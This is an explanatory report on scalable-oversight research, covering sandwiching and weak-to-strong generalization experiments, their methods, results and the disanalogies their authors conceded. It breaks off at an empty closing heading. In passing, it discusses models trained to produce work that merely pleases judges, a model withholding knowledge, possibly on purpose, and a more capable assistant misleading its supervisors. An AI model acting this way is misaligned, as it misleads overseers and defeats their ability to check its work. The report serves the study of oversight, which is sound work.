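# Acknowledged disanalogies in weak-to-strong generalization and sandwiching experiments

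## What problem do these experiments stand in for?

Sandwiching experiments and weak-to-strong experiments are used in AI safety research to study how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. This report calls that situation the target case. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022, and a team at OpenAI introduced the weak-to-strong design in 2023. Neither group could test the target case in full, so each built a stand-in from the people and models it had available. Each also acknowledged disanalogies, which are ways in which the stand-in differs from the target case.

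### A reviewer with a million lines to read

Supervising a model here means judging what it produces. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or whether it is safe to run. Asking the model would not settle either question, because the reviewer could not tell whether its answers were honest.

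The example was hypothetical in 2023, but by January 2026 it had a real counterpart, at least in size. The coding company Cursor set hundreds of AI agents to build a web browser from scratch, and they wrote over a million lines of code across 1,000 files in close to a week, according to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works", as reported in Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026). That describes the running program, which anyone can try, but not the code in the files.

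Reviewing a million lines of code at an effective pace would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed reviews of several hundred programs and found that a pace of 200 lines an hour or less was effective, meaning that reviewers caught more than half of the defects. At 200 lines an hour, a million lines take 5,000 hours, and a good share of the defects could remain.

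Cursor could have solved some of this by paying for more reviewers, since 125 people working forty-hour weeks could have read everything in the week after the agents finished. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, separate this problem of volume from the problem of output that experts cannot understand, and they warn that volume could overwhelm human oversight long before any model produces such output. AI companies already face the volume problem. As of May 2026, Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which also warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot read as fast as Claude writes.

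One response is to have AI do the reviewing as well. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that human review of AI-written code has become a formality, in which people approve a change because it looks correct and passes its tests, and because real scrutiny takes too much effort. It proposes that AI agents review most changes and people review the risky ones. This may well clear the queue, but someone then needs grounds for trusting the reviewing agent, which, as Monperrus acknowledges, may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code.

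Even with unlimited time, the reviewer might reach a routine built on a technique no human has seen before. She could read every line and still be unable to say whether it is safe. Hiring more reviewers would not help, because nobody else understands the technique either. Sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments address this second problem, the gap in understanding. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to keep supervision reliable when the model knows or can do more than its supervisor.

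### How a verdict becomes training

A mistaken verdict can do more harm than letting one bug through, because developers train models on such verdicts.

Developers first pretrain a language model by training it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. Developers then finetune the base model by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, each pairing an input with the desired output. In the experiments that follow, the desired output is often just a label, such as "correct" or "incorrect".

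For many purposes nobody can write down the ideal output, but people can say which of two outputs they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these preferences to train models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers first finetune a base model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs according to those preferences. Finally, the instruction-following model produces many outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the instruction-following model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

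Each step in this chain depends on the judgments people make at the start. If reviewers approve code because it looks right, the reward model learns to give high scores to code that looks right, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce more of it. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" even in ordinary use. It becomes a worse proxy when people cannot understand the outputs they are judging.

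Developers can sometimes leave the human judge out. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum matches the known answer or whether a program passes its tests. This works where someone can specify in advance what counts as correct. Nobody has such a check for whether code contains anything its user would object to.

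### Two stand-ins for one situation

In 2022, researchers could not directly test how well people supervise AI that exceeds them across the board. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that no such system existed yet. Better models weaken that reason, but a second obstacle remains. To find out whether supervision worked, an experimenter has to compare the outcome with correct answers, and nobody can supply those when the AI exceeds everyone. So an experiment needs tasks that are too hard for the supervisor but for which the experimenter has the correct answers.

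Sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues took from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, achieves both by using a task where the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The non-experts understand the task and try to do it honestly, but they lack some of the knowledge or skill it requires. They must get reliable performance out of a model that has more of that knowledge than they do. The experts, who could judge the work properly, take no part until the end, and the non-experts may not consult them or read what they have written.

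Cotra's example, which Bowman and colleagues repeat, is medical advice. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, along with a great deal of debunked research and uninformed social media posts. People with no medical training try to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting doctors or textbooks. They might ask the same question in many different ways and accept only the answers that stay the same. When they believe they have succeeded, doctors check the advice. If the doctors find errors, the researchers revise the method and run another round. The aim is a method reliable enough to work on the first attempt, without doctors to check the results.

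To simplify the experiment, Bowman and colleagues also allow a trustworthy answer key to replace the experts, and they used one themselves.

Burns and colleagues take the people out as well. A small language model plays the supervisor and a large one plays the system under supervision. In the wording of their field the small model is the weak supervisor and the large one is the strong student, and the correct labels, which the experimenters hold, are the ground truth. This costs some realism, since a small model is a poor likeness of a human being. In return, any laboratory with two models of different sizes can run the experiment on any task with known answers, and it gets results quickly because it has no participants to recruit. Set side by side, the substitutions look like this:

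| In the target case | In sandwiching | In weak-to-strong experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity, as the supervisor | Non-experts | A small model, the weak supervisor |
| A model more capable than the people supervising it | A current model, which knows more than the non-experts but less than the experts | A larger current model, the strong student |
| Supervision, in whatever form people can manage | Non-experts question, prompt or train the model | The small model labels examples, and the experimenters finetune the large model on those labels |
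| The truth, which nobody can look up | Experts' judgement, or an answer key | Known labels |

### Measuring how much comes through

A weak-to-strong experiment takes three training runs, and Burns and colleagues lay them out as follows.

1. Finetune the small model on correct labels for some task, and measure its accuracy on a test. This is the weak score. Then have the small model label a fresh set of examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
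2. Finetune the large model on those imperfect labels, and measure it on the same test. This is the student score.
3. Finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its test result is the strong ceiling.

The student score normally falls somewhere between the other two. To say where, Burns and colleagues define the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

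In an invented example, the small model gets 60% of the test questions right, and the large model gets 80% after training on correct labels and 70% after training on the small model's labels. The student has closed 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. PGR would be 0 if the student only matched its supervisor, 1 if it reached the ceiling, and negative if it did worse than its supervisor.

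PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap. If the weak score were 90%, the ceiling 92% and the student 91%, PGR would again be 0.5, even though the student gained only one point. A PGR of 1 means only that the student matches the ceiling, so in the first example that student would still get one question in five wrong.

Nobody could compute this measure in the target case, because all three scores require correct labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this but still use the labels for scientific purposes, without letting the student train on them. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) still used the same pairing of small and large models and the same 0-to-1 scale.

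### Eliciting and teaching

A supervisor who gets four questions in ten wrong might still be useful if the strong model already has the relevant knowledge. The supervisor would then only have to get the model to use that knowledge, which is called elicitation, rather than teach it something new, which would require knowing the answers.

Lambert gives a simple example of elicitation. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments of loosely related web text. Tülu 3 405B, a further-trained version of that model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. The extra training changed how the model responds to a question but did not have to supply the name, which the base model already produced.

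Burns and colleagues hope for something similar on harder tasks. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should also have some internal grasp of whether that code does what the user asked. The supervisor's labels, even with errors, might then be enough to indicate which question the model should answer, and the model could answer it from its own knowledge. Sandwiching relies on the same idea. Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as finetuning on a modest amount of good data, makes it perform well. If a capable model still does badly when someone simply asks it to do the task, they call it misaligned on that task. The non-experts try to close this gap between what the model can do and what it does when asked.

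Elicitation and teaching are hard to tell apart. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same score before training, and that accuracy can rise with more data in both cases. They propose measuring how much information training moves from the examples into the model. For each training example, they take the model's prediction error just before it learns from that example and subtract the finished model's average error on new examples, then add up the differences. Their reasoning is that a hidden ability may need very little data to surface, while a missing one has to be learned from the data. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues against using the type of training to decide, as in the rule that finetuning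 elicits abilities and reinforcement learning creates them.

The ceiling in the PGR formula may be higher than elicitation alone could reach. Burns and colleagues describe it as "intuitively" everything the strong model knows, but finetuning on correct labels might also teach the model a few things it did not know. If so, PGR understates how much of the existing knowledge the weak labels brought out.

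Researchers disagree about how well elicitation describes the training of current models. Lambert used to promote the view that training after pretraining mostly draws out abilities the model already has, but now expects this to hold only for lighter training recipes, as developers devote a growing share of their compute to reinforcement learning.

### Why authors list the differences

Each row of the table shows a way the experiment could mislead. Small models may make different mistakes from people. Sandwiching experiments are possible because experts can still check the model, which they could not do in the target case.

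Burns and colleagues treat listing such differences as part of the method. They call a setup analogous if its results do not rely on assumptions that will break down in the future, and they ask researchers to make their setups more analogous and list the disanalogies that remain. Readers can use the list to judge when to stop trusting a result, and other researchers can change one listed feature, rerun the experiment and see whether the result holds. Burns and colleagues say their own work removes one large disanalogy from earlier studies, in which people supervised models less capable than themselves, but leaves others in place. How much a remaining disanalogy matters depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. For example, a disanalogy that inflates every student's score could invalidate an estimate of PGR but not a comparison between two training methods.

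## What did the first sandwiching experiment show, and what did its authors concede?

Cotra's 2021 proposal began with a frustration about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Cotra suspected that it could give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it wrote whatever an anonymous forum user might plausibly write next. Cotra asked researchers to find tasks like this, where a model seems to contain more relevant knowledge than its users have, and to work out how those users could get at that knowledge. They would also need a way to tell whether the model's answers were the best it could produce.

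People will eventually have to supervise models that outdo them at nearly everything. Cotra's main reason for starting in 2021 was to practice for this while models were still too weak to do catastrophic damage.

Sandwiching was the most concrete version of the idea. Besides medical advice, Cotra suggested having people who can't program train a coding model, or people who speak only one of two languages train a translator. Experts would first train a version of the model, and the non-experts would then try to match it without the experts' help. The expert-trained version sets the standard, much as the strong ceiling does in weak-to-strong experiments. Cotra left the method open, but expected it to involve techniques like having models explain technical terms or splitting a hard judgement among many people.

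### Two loops and two shortcuts

In November 2022 Bowman and colleagues published their experiment together with a more exact protocol, which arranges the rounds of trying and checking in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts make attempts until they are convinced that they have succeeded. In the outer loop, the experts compare the result with a model trained under their own careful supervision, and the method is revised if necessary. The outer loop ends with a verdict on whether any method of the type under study is good enough and, if none is, on how often such methods fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

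The target case has only the inner loop. No experts check the result at the end, so the non-experts have to judge correctly when to stop.

The protocol became a common way to test scalable oversight methods, and a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, calls it the "dominant paradigm." The 2022 experiment simplified the protocol in two ways, which Bowman and colleagues call relaxations. Participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it or look inside it, and an answer key replaced the experts.

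They think keeping the model fixed is a minor limitation. If people can reliably get good answers out of a model by talking to it, that is already useful, and developers could later train the model on those answers. Using an answer key has a clearer drawback, because it removes the expert-trained model from the comparison. With a key, researchers can count the wrong answers, but they can't tell how much better the same model would have done if experts had trained it.

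### Ten people and an assistant

The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. It often made mistakes on both of the tasks that Bowman and colleagues chose.

One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions taken largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other was QuALITY, which asks multiple-choice questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes, although reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes.

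Participants lack knowledge they need for MMLU, and extra time would not give them much of it. On QuALITY they lack only time, since anyone fluent in English with a college education could answer the questions after reading the text properly. QuALITY is therefore more like reviewing too many lines of code than reviewing code nobody understands.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten participants, five for each task. Each answered 100 questions while chatting with the assistant and then a different 100 alone. They gave a confidence level with every answer and then saw the correct one. A reset button cleared the assistant's memory of the conversation, which helped because the assistant tended to stay consistent with its earlier mistakes.

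Bowman and colleagues dropped one participant from each task before computing the results, so the figures for people come from four people per task:

| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57% | 49% |
| Four people alone, voting | 66% | 50% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the assistant (average) | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the assistant, voting | 78% | 86% |
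| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The votes give more weight to people who were more confident. The assistant alone did best when it wrote out its reasoning twenty times and based its answer on the attempt a reward model picked as most promising. On MMLU it also saw five solved questions beforehand.

The assistant raised the average person's accuracy by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. People with the assistant also beat the assistant's own best scores by about 10 points on each task. The second result is more interesting because participants could not have achieved it by copying the assistant's answers, so they must have recognised a fair number of its mistakes.

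According to their notes, participants learned on MMLU to trust the assistant on facts and distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Several asked for definitions of the terms in a question before asking the question itself, so that a wrong answer would not influence their thinking. Others turned each answer option into a separate true-or-false question and pressed reset between them, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story to check that they were real.

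The samples are small. With 100 questions, one person's score of around 75% has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, and averaging four people over the same questions narrows that only somewhat. The gap between non-experts and the assistant was also small on MMLU, where a vote among four unassisted people did as well as the assistant at its best. The expert figures are rough too. The 90% for MMLU is what the benchmark's creators guessed a committee of experts would score, and the 94% for QuALITY comes from people who read without a time limit. Still, all eight remaining participants scored above 71% with help, so the improvement does not depend on one or two gifted users.

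### More accurate and more certain

A supervisor also has to know which of her judgements to rely on. Bowman and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident people said they were and how often they were right. The assistant cut this error from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY but doubled it from 6 points to 12 on MMLU.

On MMLU, people slightly underrated themselves when working alone and overrated themselves with the assistant. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. On QuALITY, they badly underrated themselves alone, but with the assistant their confidence roughly matched their accuracy.

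A likely explanation is that QuALITY participants could look things up in the story, whereas MMLU participants had little besides what the assistant told them. If so, the MMLU result is the better guide to the target case, where the supervisor won't have a text to search either. On MMLU, the assistant made people more accurate but also overconfident.

The combined votes show the same problem more sharply. The four assisted participants together reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and they were right on 81% of those. On QuALITY they reached it on 89 questions and were right on 88%. So about 16 of the group's 22 mistakes on MMLU, and about 11 of its 14 on QuALITY, came at that confidence level.

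Part of this comes from the vote, which multiplies the probabilities that the four people gave to each option. If all four put 60% on the same answer, that answer ends up above 99% once the results are scaled to add up to 100%. This would be reasonable if the four had judged independently, but they had all questioned the same assistant and could have picked up the same mistake. A team of human supervisors who all rely on one model would have the same problem.

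### Showing people the answers

Bowman and colleagues do not think their results justify using this technique to oversee more capable systems, and they give six reasons. The most serious is probably that participants saw the correct answer after every question.

The researchers showed participants the correct answer after each question so that they would notice which strategies worked and try a wider range of them. But this removes the hard part of the inner loop, which is deciding that a method is reliable enough to use when nobody can confirm that it is. Participants who see the answers can track when the assistant is wrong, which a supervisor in the target case can't do.

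Feedback probably didn't inflate the reported improvement by much. Two of the four MMLU participants and three of the four QuALITY participants did better on the second half of the assisted questions than on the first, with an average gain of 0.7%. Participants also answered the assisted questions first, so anything they learned would have helped them on the unassisted ones too and made the assistant look less useful.

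That is only partly reassuring. Comparing halves would miss whatever people picked up in the first ten or twenty questions. They learned some relevant things even earlier, from the instructions, which told QuALITY participants that the assistant alone would get less than three quarters of the questions right. The instructions also explained that it tends to stick to its mistakes, and passed on a tip from earlier participants about asking detailed questions. The researchers could supply the accuracy figure only because they had an answer key, which they would not have for a model whose answers nobody can check.

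The participants' overconfidence on MMLU seems more worrying because they learned the correct answer after every question. People without feedback would probably be at least as overconfident. Bowman and colleagues planned to let participants in future experiments practise on a different task instead.

### The two people left out

Bowman and colleagues dropped the two participants who did best working alone. One scored 84% on MMLU, where the other four averaged 57%, and the second scored 89% on QuALITY, where the others averaged 49%. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but their interactions with the two suggested that one was very good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

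Each of them, working alone, scored higher than the combined vote of the four others with the assistant, which reached 78% and 86%. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it suggests how far above the rest they were.

There is a good case for excluding these two participants. Sandwiching needs people who know less than the model, and these two beat the model's best score. In this respect, excluding them brings the experiment closer to the target case, where no supervisor outperforms the model. Including them would raise the unassisted averages to about 63% and 57%, still below the model's best score on both tasks.

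The researchers chose whom to drop after seeing how people scored alone. Removing the top scorer lowers the unassisted average and leaves more room for improvement. Bowman and colleagues call this selection effect real but unavoidable, and say it makes it harder to spot cases where the assistant fails to help at all. A strong participant might have gained nothing from the assistant, or lost points by listening to it, and neither would appear in the published results. The selection is a bigger problem for estimating how much assistance helps people in general than for the finding that people who lacked the knowledge could beat the assistant they relied on.

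### Where the method itself falls short

The other four reasons concern the tasks and the technique. The relaxations limit the experiment to multiple-choice questions with one clear answer and exclude retraining the model. A real supervisor would often have to judge work with no single right answer, such as a plan or a large piece of software, and would first have to decide what counts as good.

Multiple-choice questions are also fairly common on the web, so the assistant had already been trained to some extent on the task people were using it for. Bowman and colleagues expect oversight to matter most when people ask a model for something quite unlike what it learned to do, and we can learn little about that situation from this experiment.

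Then there is whatever the assistant knew and didn't mention. Talking to a model brings out only what it will write when someone asks, and Bowman and colleagues suspect that other incentives, or tools for inspecting the model's internals, could bring out a good deal more. For an exam question this just means a lower score. With a more capable system, the missing piece might be the one fact that would have changed the supervisor's mind. (Whether a model might hold it back on purpose is a separate matter.)

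Finally, the technique was not reliable enough for high stakes. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible, and they print one such conversation in full. In it, the participant had to say which leadership style got the most work out of the subjects in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The participant did roughly what the most careful users did, asking for background, resetting the chat, asking whether the hands-off style had produced the most work, resetting again, and asking the same about the authoritarian style. The assistant said no both times, and the first time it added that the democratic group had been the most productive. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian".

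The transcript contained a clue, because the assistant's last reply contradicted what it had written one conversation earlier. It said that "participative" leadership had produced the most work and listed democratic leadership among the styles that had done worse. The participant either missed this or took the two words to mean the same thing, and never asked the assistant about the democratic option separately. Cotra's medical example also uses the strategy of asking again and looking for contradictions. The strategy only works if the person notices the contradiction, and it can't work when the model makes the same mistake every time.

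### Would the experts notice?

When Cotra published the proposal in 2021, the main worry was already that work could look right without being right. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, responded that any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback was doomed. Its outputs, he said, would be optimised to please the people judging them, so they would also please investors and engineers, whether or not they were good.

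Wentworth made an exception for sandwiching, which he called the most promising part of the proposal, because experts check the result. He insisted that those experts take no part in the training, and Cotra regretted not stressing that rule more. Wentworth also put an 80% probability on nobody solving the problem in a way that works across fields without a major conceptual advance. Cotra thought too little work had gone into the problem for anyone to know whether it was fairly easy or very hard, and that failed attempts might produce the missing ideas.

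Wentworth replied that people had been failing at versions of this problem for centuries. In his example, a business owner who knows no law hires a lawyer who doesn't know the business, and the contract they write is usually worse than one by an owner who knows both. Rohin Shah, another researcher, suggested that an owner with a year to study the law might do as well, and that AI could one day provide something like that year of thought by dividing the question among many short-term helpers. Wentworth saw no reason to expect that many people thinking briefly would match one person thinking for a long time.

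The 2022 results don't settle this. On MMLU, people with an assistant closed a little over half of the gap between their unaided scores and the estimated expert scores, and on QuALITY they closed somewhat more. That is better than one might expect from Wentworth's pessimistic analogy, but it is still well short of expert performance, and the tasks were only exam questions.

Expert checking catches flawed work that fools only non-experts. The leadership question is an example, since the answer key exposed a mistake that the participant couldn't have seen. Flawed work that also convinces the experts would pass. An answer key is stricter than a panel of experts because persuasive writing can't change it, but keys exist only for questions that somebody has already settled.

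Expert checks also become less reliable with repeated use. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on risks from advanced AI, saw value in testing whether a method that works on easily fooled people also satisfies people who are harder to fool, provided that researchers don't try too many times or with too capable a system. In the outer loop, a team that keeps revising its method until the experts approve may end up with one that produces work whose faults those experts overlook. New experts and tasks would help, but the team would have to hold them back until the end.

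The 2022 experiment also barely tested the weak point that Wentworth identified, because nobody trained the assistant to win these participants' approval. Earlier RLHF training had rewarded it for answers that people preferred, which may explain why some of its errors sounded so plausible. In the full protocol, the participants' approval could feed back into training, and the model would then learn to produce whatever convinces people who can't tell good work from bad. Bowman and colleagues hold that success with a fixed model is nearly as strong as evidence from the full protocol, which seems too generous on this point. They do list the lack of retraining among their limitations, but they treat retraining as a way to improve performance, not as a source of error that their experiment leaves out.

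Yudkowsky had a more basic complaint, which Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, shared. GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge, but nobody knew where in the model it was. Both men wanted researchers to look for it there instead of using better feedback to improve the model's answers. Cotra replied that there was room for both kinds of work and reworded the proposal to emphasize human feedback less. Bowman and colleagues' concession about knowledge the assistant never mentions is a milder form of the same complaint.

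Hubinger also worried that making a model useful in a field such as medicine would take a lot of engineering unrelated to supervision. He preferred to ask researchers to make models answer honestly. Cotra thought this would lead people to fix errors that anyone can spot, when the interesting cases are those where the model's knowledge exceeds its trainers'. Hubinger found that persuasive, but he still expected researchers to waste a good deal of effort on product work.

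Cotra and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply over what happens once there are no better-informed humans left to do the checking. Cotra's working assumption was that methods which let less capable people reproduce the judgements of more capable ones would have a good chance of still working at that point. Yudkowsky answered that this depends on conditions the experiment may have met without anyone noticing. The model may have been too weak to represent human psychology in detail, or researchers may have applied only a little optimisation or tested the model in the same surroundings in which they trained it. He wanted authors to state such conditions whenever they reported a success. Bowman and colleagues partly did so in the six reasons they gave the following year, most clearly when they admitted that the assistant already had practice at multiple-choice questions. They did not discuss whether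 a more capable assistant would have been better at misleading the people who questioned it.

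## What did the weak-to-strong experiments find, and which differences did their authors list?

Burns and colleagues published their weak-to-strong experiments in December 2023. They stated more of the conditions behind their results than Bowman and colleagues had a year earlier, and they had more results to qualify because they paired supervisors and students of many sizes on 24 tasks.

### Small supervisors and much larger students

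All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family. They shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data but differed in size, and the compute used to pretrain them varied by a factor of ten million. By a "GPT-2-level" supervisor, Burns and colleagues mean a model from this family about as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, not GPT-2 itself.

Using many model sizes let the researchers measure how the results change as the gap between supervisor and student widens. That trend may matter more than any single score, because nobody knows how wide the gap will be in the target case.

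Most of the tasks came from 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. Burns and colleagues turned them all into yes-or-no questions, with the answers balanced so that guessing would score 50%. For a multiple-choice question, for example, the model had to judge separately whether each option was correct. The supervisor learned from half of each dataset and labelled the other half with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an option is correct.

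The chess task used puzzles from the website Lichess. The model received the moves of a game as text and had to write the best next move. This was the only task where the model produced an answer instead of judging one. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and the student on another 50,000.

The last task was reward modelling, with data that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Given a conversation and two possible responses, the model had to predict which one a human labeller had preferred. This task is the closest to how developers train assistants, but Burns and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train an assistant with it. The "correct" labels were themselves human preferences, so a student that reached the ceiling would have learned to predict what people like rather than what is good in ways people can't see.

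Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, which risks producing methods that work only on the tasks they used. To limit this risk, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end.

### What plain finetuning recovered

In the simplest version of the experiment, called naive finetuning, the student trains on the supervisor's labels, with no correction for the mistakes in them.

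On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when the supervisor was very weak and the student was far larger. The largest students often recovered more than 50%. The fraction recovered (PGR) rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The increase with student size is encouraging if students keep growing while the supervisor stays the same.

The trend was the opposite in chess, where PGR for a given supervisor fell as the student grew. It was above 40% for some pairs close in size, but near zero with the smallest supervisors. Some students did worse than the same model without finetuning.

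In reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student.

Still, students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. Burns and colleagues remark that it is not obvious why this happens, since training pushes the student to match the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. The finding also held when EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, used the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The student outperformed the supervisor on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement.

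Students may also have learned more than their answers showed. Burns and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the base model, while full finetuning on correct labels reached 82%. When they finetuned the model on weak labels before training the probe, the probe reached 78%, noticeably better than the finetuned student's own answers. So training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model. That fits the idea that the labels elicit existing knowledge, although nobody could train such a probe in the target case, because it needs correct labels.

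Burns and colleagues also concluded that naive finetuning is not enough. Even in the good cases a large part of the gap remained, and *Trust Functions* (2026) describes such a persistent gap as a common finding of the early studies. In 2023 Burns and colleagues wrote that RLHF without further work "will likely scale poorly" to models more capable than people. The version they presented at a machine learning conference in July 2024 replaced "will likely" with "may". The softer wording seems right, because the experiment involved no people and stopped before the reinforcement learning.

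### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues tried three main remedies. The most successful, an auxiliary confidence loss, lets the student overrule labels that conflict with what it already knows. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, and theirs has two terms:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

x is a training example, such as a question with a proposed answer. f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is correct, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predictions that differ from their target, so the first term pulls the student towards the supervisor's label. In the second term, f̂_t(x) is 1 if the student's own probability exceeds a threshold t and 0 otherwise, so this term makes the student more confident in its own answer. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

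The formula is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the supervisor's prediction and the student's thresholded prediction, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student gives it 80%, which is above the threshold and so is rounded up to 1. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 30%. With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so training makes the student slightly more confident. If the supervisor gave the answer a 0% chance, the target would still be 75%.

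A student that had not yet learned the task would just become more confident in its first guesses if its own predictions carried that much weight. Burns and colleagues therefore start α at zero and raise it over the first fifth of training, so the student has time to learn the task from the labels. The method also reinforces the student's answer when the student is wrong and the supervisor is right. It should therefore help only when the student is considerably more capable than its supervisor, and the results are consistent with this.

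With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues report that GPT-4, trained this way by a GPT-2-level supervisor, typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. This was far above the supervisor's level but noticeably below GPT-4's full ability.

The method had little effect or made results slightly worse when the student was small or close in size to the supervisor. It could also fail on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. It did not work on the ChatGPT preference data.

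It also relies on some knowledge about the answers. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half of the examples in each batch count as correct, which suits the datasets they had balanced. They acknowledge that this is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers. The balancing made little difference for most pairs of models and datasets, but it helped significantly in a few settings.

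In EleutherAI's tests, the confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the original result, since Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at roughly those model sizes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a version of the loss that adjusts the balance between supervisor and student during training.

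### Smaller steps and unlabelled text

Bootstrapping, an older proposal in AI safety, is to align a model slightly more capable than humans, use it to supervise a more capable one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tested this on chess, where students had learned well from supervisors close to their own size. The small model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled new puzzles for a larger one still, and that model supervised the final student. PGR improved, most for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising as the gap between the original supervisor and the final student widened, whereas it had levelled off without the intermediate steps.

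Bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, since PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap between models widened, which leaves little to gain from smaller steps. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which tests a different training method, also found larger improvements when the two models were closer in size. It is unclear whether the chain can be made much longer. Burns and colleagues used only two intermediate models, and in 2024 they asked whether bootstrapping leads to model collapse, the degradation that can occur when models train on other models' output.

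For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues tried a different method, which they call generative finetuning. They suspected that a base model doesn't readily represent which response a person would prefer. Earlier research had found that a language model trained on online reviews develops a clear internal representation of sentiment, even without labels marking which reviews are positive. So before giving the student any preference labels, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations and all the candidate responses, good and bad, with the ratings removed.

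Generative finetuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. It also improves models that train on correct labels, so Burns and colleagues compared the students with a ceiling model that had also been finetuned this way. PGR reached 30–40% only when they also stopped training at the best moment, which they could find only with correct labels. Another limitation is that people or stronger models had written some of the responses, so the student trained on better work than its supervisor could have produced.

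Several other methods failed or helped only in some cases. Training only on the labels that the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70–80%. Standard methods for preventing overfitting made no significant difference. Burns and colleagues had not tuned these methods carefully, so some may work better than they did in these experiments.

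The confidence loss therefore worked best for language tasks, bootstrapping for chess and generative finetuning for reward modelling. Burns and colleagues learned this by comparing the students' answers with correct labels. A supervisor in the target case would not know which remedy suits a new task, and the wrong choice could leave the student worse off than plain finetuning. EleutherAI similarly concludes from its own uneven results that, even if a model happens to generalize in the desired way, someone has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

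Human preferences between chat responses remained difficult to predict for a long time. In 2026, Wen and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on public preference data, using much smaller models than GPT-4, and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. They then gave the problem to a team of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, and the agents reached 0.97 within five days. The agents invented and tested their own training methods, and could have their predictions scored against the correct labels an unlimited number of times.

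### The differences they listed

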